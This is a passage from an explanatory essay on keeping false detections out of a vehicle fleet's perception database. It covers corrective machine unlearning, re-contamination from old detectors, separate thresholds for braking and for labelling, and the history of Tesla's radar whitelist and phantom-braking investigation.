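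Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have developed methods, called machine unlearning, that remove the influence of particular examples from existing weights. Much of this work concerns privacy, where a person asks for specific data to be removed and the developer knows which examples to target, but an operator with a false-positive loop usually knows only some of the bad entries.

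Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, examined this harder problem. Popular unlearning methods did not restore accuracy on the affected kind of data unless nearly all the bad examples were known. Retraining from scratch without the known bad examples, which is the standard other methods try to match for privacy requests, had the same limitation because the unknown ones stayed in the training set.

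SSD (selective synaptic dampening) was a partial exception. It weakens the network connections that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest. With only some of the bad examples identified, it removed the effect of BadNet, an attack that trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. The pattern is the same in every poisoned image, which may explain why a subset was enough. Shadows at bus shelters also have much in common, but they resemble pedestrians, so weakening the connections that matter for the shadows could make the detector miss people.

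Later work has not solved this problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), drawing on 2025 research by Pawelczyk and colleagues, reports that existing unlearning methods degrade rapidly when fewer than 80 per cent of the bad examples are known, and fail when the corruption is adversarial or large-scale. Audits that find a few hundred false entries by sampling will fall far short of that threshold. But the operator can use the pattern in those entries to search more widely, checking all tall, dark detections at bus shelters in late sun against lidar.

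#### When the error comes back

A cleaned database will collect the same false positives again if a model that learned the error is still running. Suppose 2 per cent of the fleet's cars still use the old detector, and 50 cars pass the shelter each sunny afternoon. On average, one car will add the phantom pedestrian back to the database on each of those afternoons. The operator therefore has to replace the old detectors, or refuse their uploads, before reopening the database.

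Errors can also persist in copies held elsewhere. According to Goudey and colleagues, a genetic database record that came directly from another in the same family of databases usually updates with it automatically, but a record that only borrowed its label usually does not, because nothing documents the connection. They also describe two studies that found thousands of spurious proteins derived from contaminated samples, and they expect later records to keep drawing on these proteins even if curators correct or remove the originals.

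One defence is to replace the deleted entry with a marker recording that somebody checked the site and found nothing. A new report from that site then needs stronger evidence to enter the database. But the marker can also suppress reports of a real pedestrian who stands there next year, so it needs an expiry date, just as the original entry did.

### The cost in missed objects

The main objection to all these measures is that a system storing fewer false positives will miss more real objects. In the corridor experiment, the detector trained on everything would find 974 of every 1,000 people and make about 2,570 false detections. The final detector would find 936 and make about 50. Most people would accept that trade-off for counting visitors to a coffee machine, but missing 38 more pedestrians per 1,000 would be a bad result for a car.

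Much of the conflict disappears if the car uses different thresholds for acting and for storing. It should brake when the probability of a pedestrian exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1 per cent. It can brake for a shadow at that threshold without uploading it as a confirmed pedestrian, because a training label should be right, and a possibility is only enough to justify braking.

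If the fleet leaves detections of intermediate confidence out of the labels, training treats them as background, as it did with the unlabelled trees in Kim and Moghimi's experiment. Engineers can instead exclude those parts of the image from training, so that they count neither as pedestrians nor as background, much as the corridor system ignored uncertain patches. The next detector then gets fewer hard examples, so people need to label some of the excluded ones. When people checked the low-confidence images in the tree experiment, false positives and misses both fell, so reducing one does not always increase the other.

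The objection is strongest for objects that only one sensor can detect. If only radar can detect cyclists in fog, a rule that requires confirmation from a camera will always exclude them from the database. The operator will not see this gap in an audit of stored entries. These cases need other evidence, such as a later sighting of the same cyclist outside the fog.

### Tesla's list of harmless radar echoes

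Tesla's whitelist reverses this trade-off, because a wrong entry in a list of things to ignore causes misses from the start. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that its cars would be able to brake on radar evidence without confirmation from the camera. Radar works through fog and rain, but metal reflects it strongly, and the hollow base of a drinks can may look like a large obstacle. Overhead signs and bridges are harder still, because they appear to be in the car's path where the road dips or rises ahead of them, and satellite positioning does not measure height accurately enough to rule that out.

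The plan began with a form of quarantine, in which the cars would only note where radar detected stationary objects. Each car would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. Objects that several cars had passed safely, with Autopilot on or off, would then join the whitelist, which tied each one to a map position. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would start to brake gently on radar alone. The force would rise to full strength as the system became about 99.99 per cent certain of a collision.

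A safe pass under a bridge is independent evidence that the bridge is not an obstacle, but it doesn't show that the road below will stay clear. If a lorry breaks down under the bridge, its echo comes from nearly the same place, and a car that ignores echoes there could ignore the lorry as well. Past traffic is weak evidence about that risk, since even 1,000 passes without a stopped lorry would show only that the chance of meeting one is probably below 0.3 per cent per pass.

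The rule could also list a real hazard if drivers steered around it. Several cars might safely pass a skip that juts into the lane because their drivers saw it and moved over. Tesla's statement does not explain how the system would distinguish this from driving under a sign. A careful version would count only cars that kept to the same path, store the height and strength of the expected echo, and cancel the exemption if either changed. The camera could still detect the lorry or the skip, but radar was supposed to help most when the camera could not.

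Tesla doesn't appear to have said publicly what happened to the list. The list lost its purpose in new cars when Tesla stopped fitting radar, which *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) dates to 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, explained the decision at a computer vision conference. He described training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video.

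False braking then became a larger public issue. A report in the AI Incident Database counts 107 complaints to the US road safety regulator in three months, up from 34 in the previous 22 months. The loss of radar, and with it the list, may have contributed, but the complaints also followed a recall over false emergency braking, which may have prompted more drivers to report problems. The regulator opened an investigation in 2022 that came to cover about 695,000 cars. Tesla issued software updates early that year. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) gives 45 reported incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for 2026 up to the closure. The regulator closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). These figures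 do not show whether the list ever prevented false braking or concealed an obstacle.
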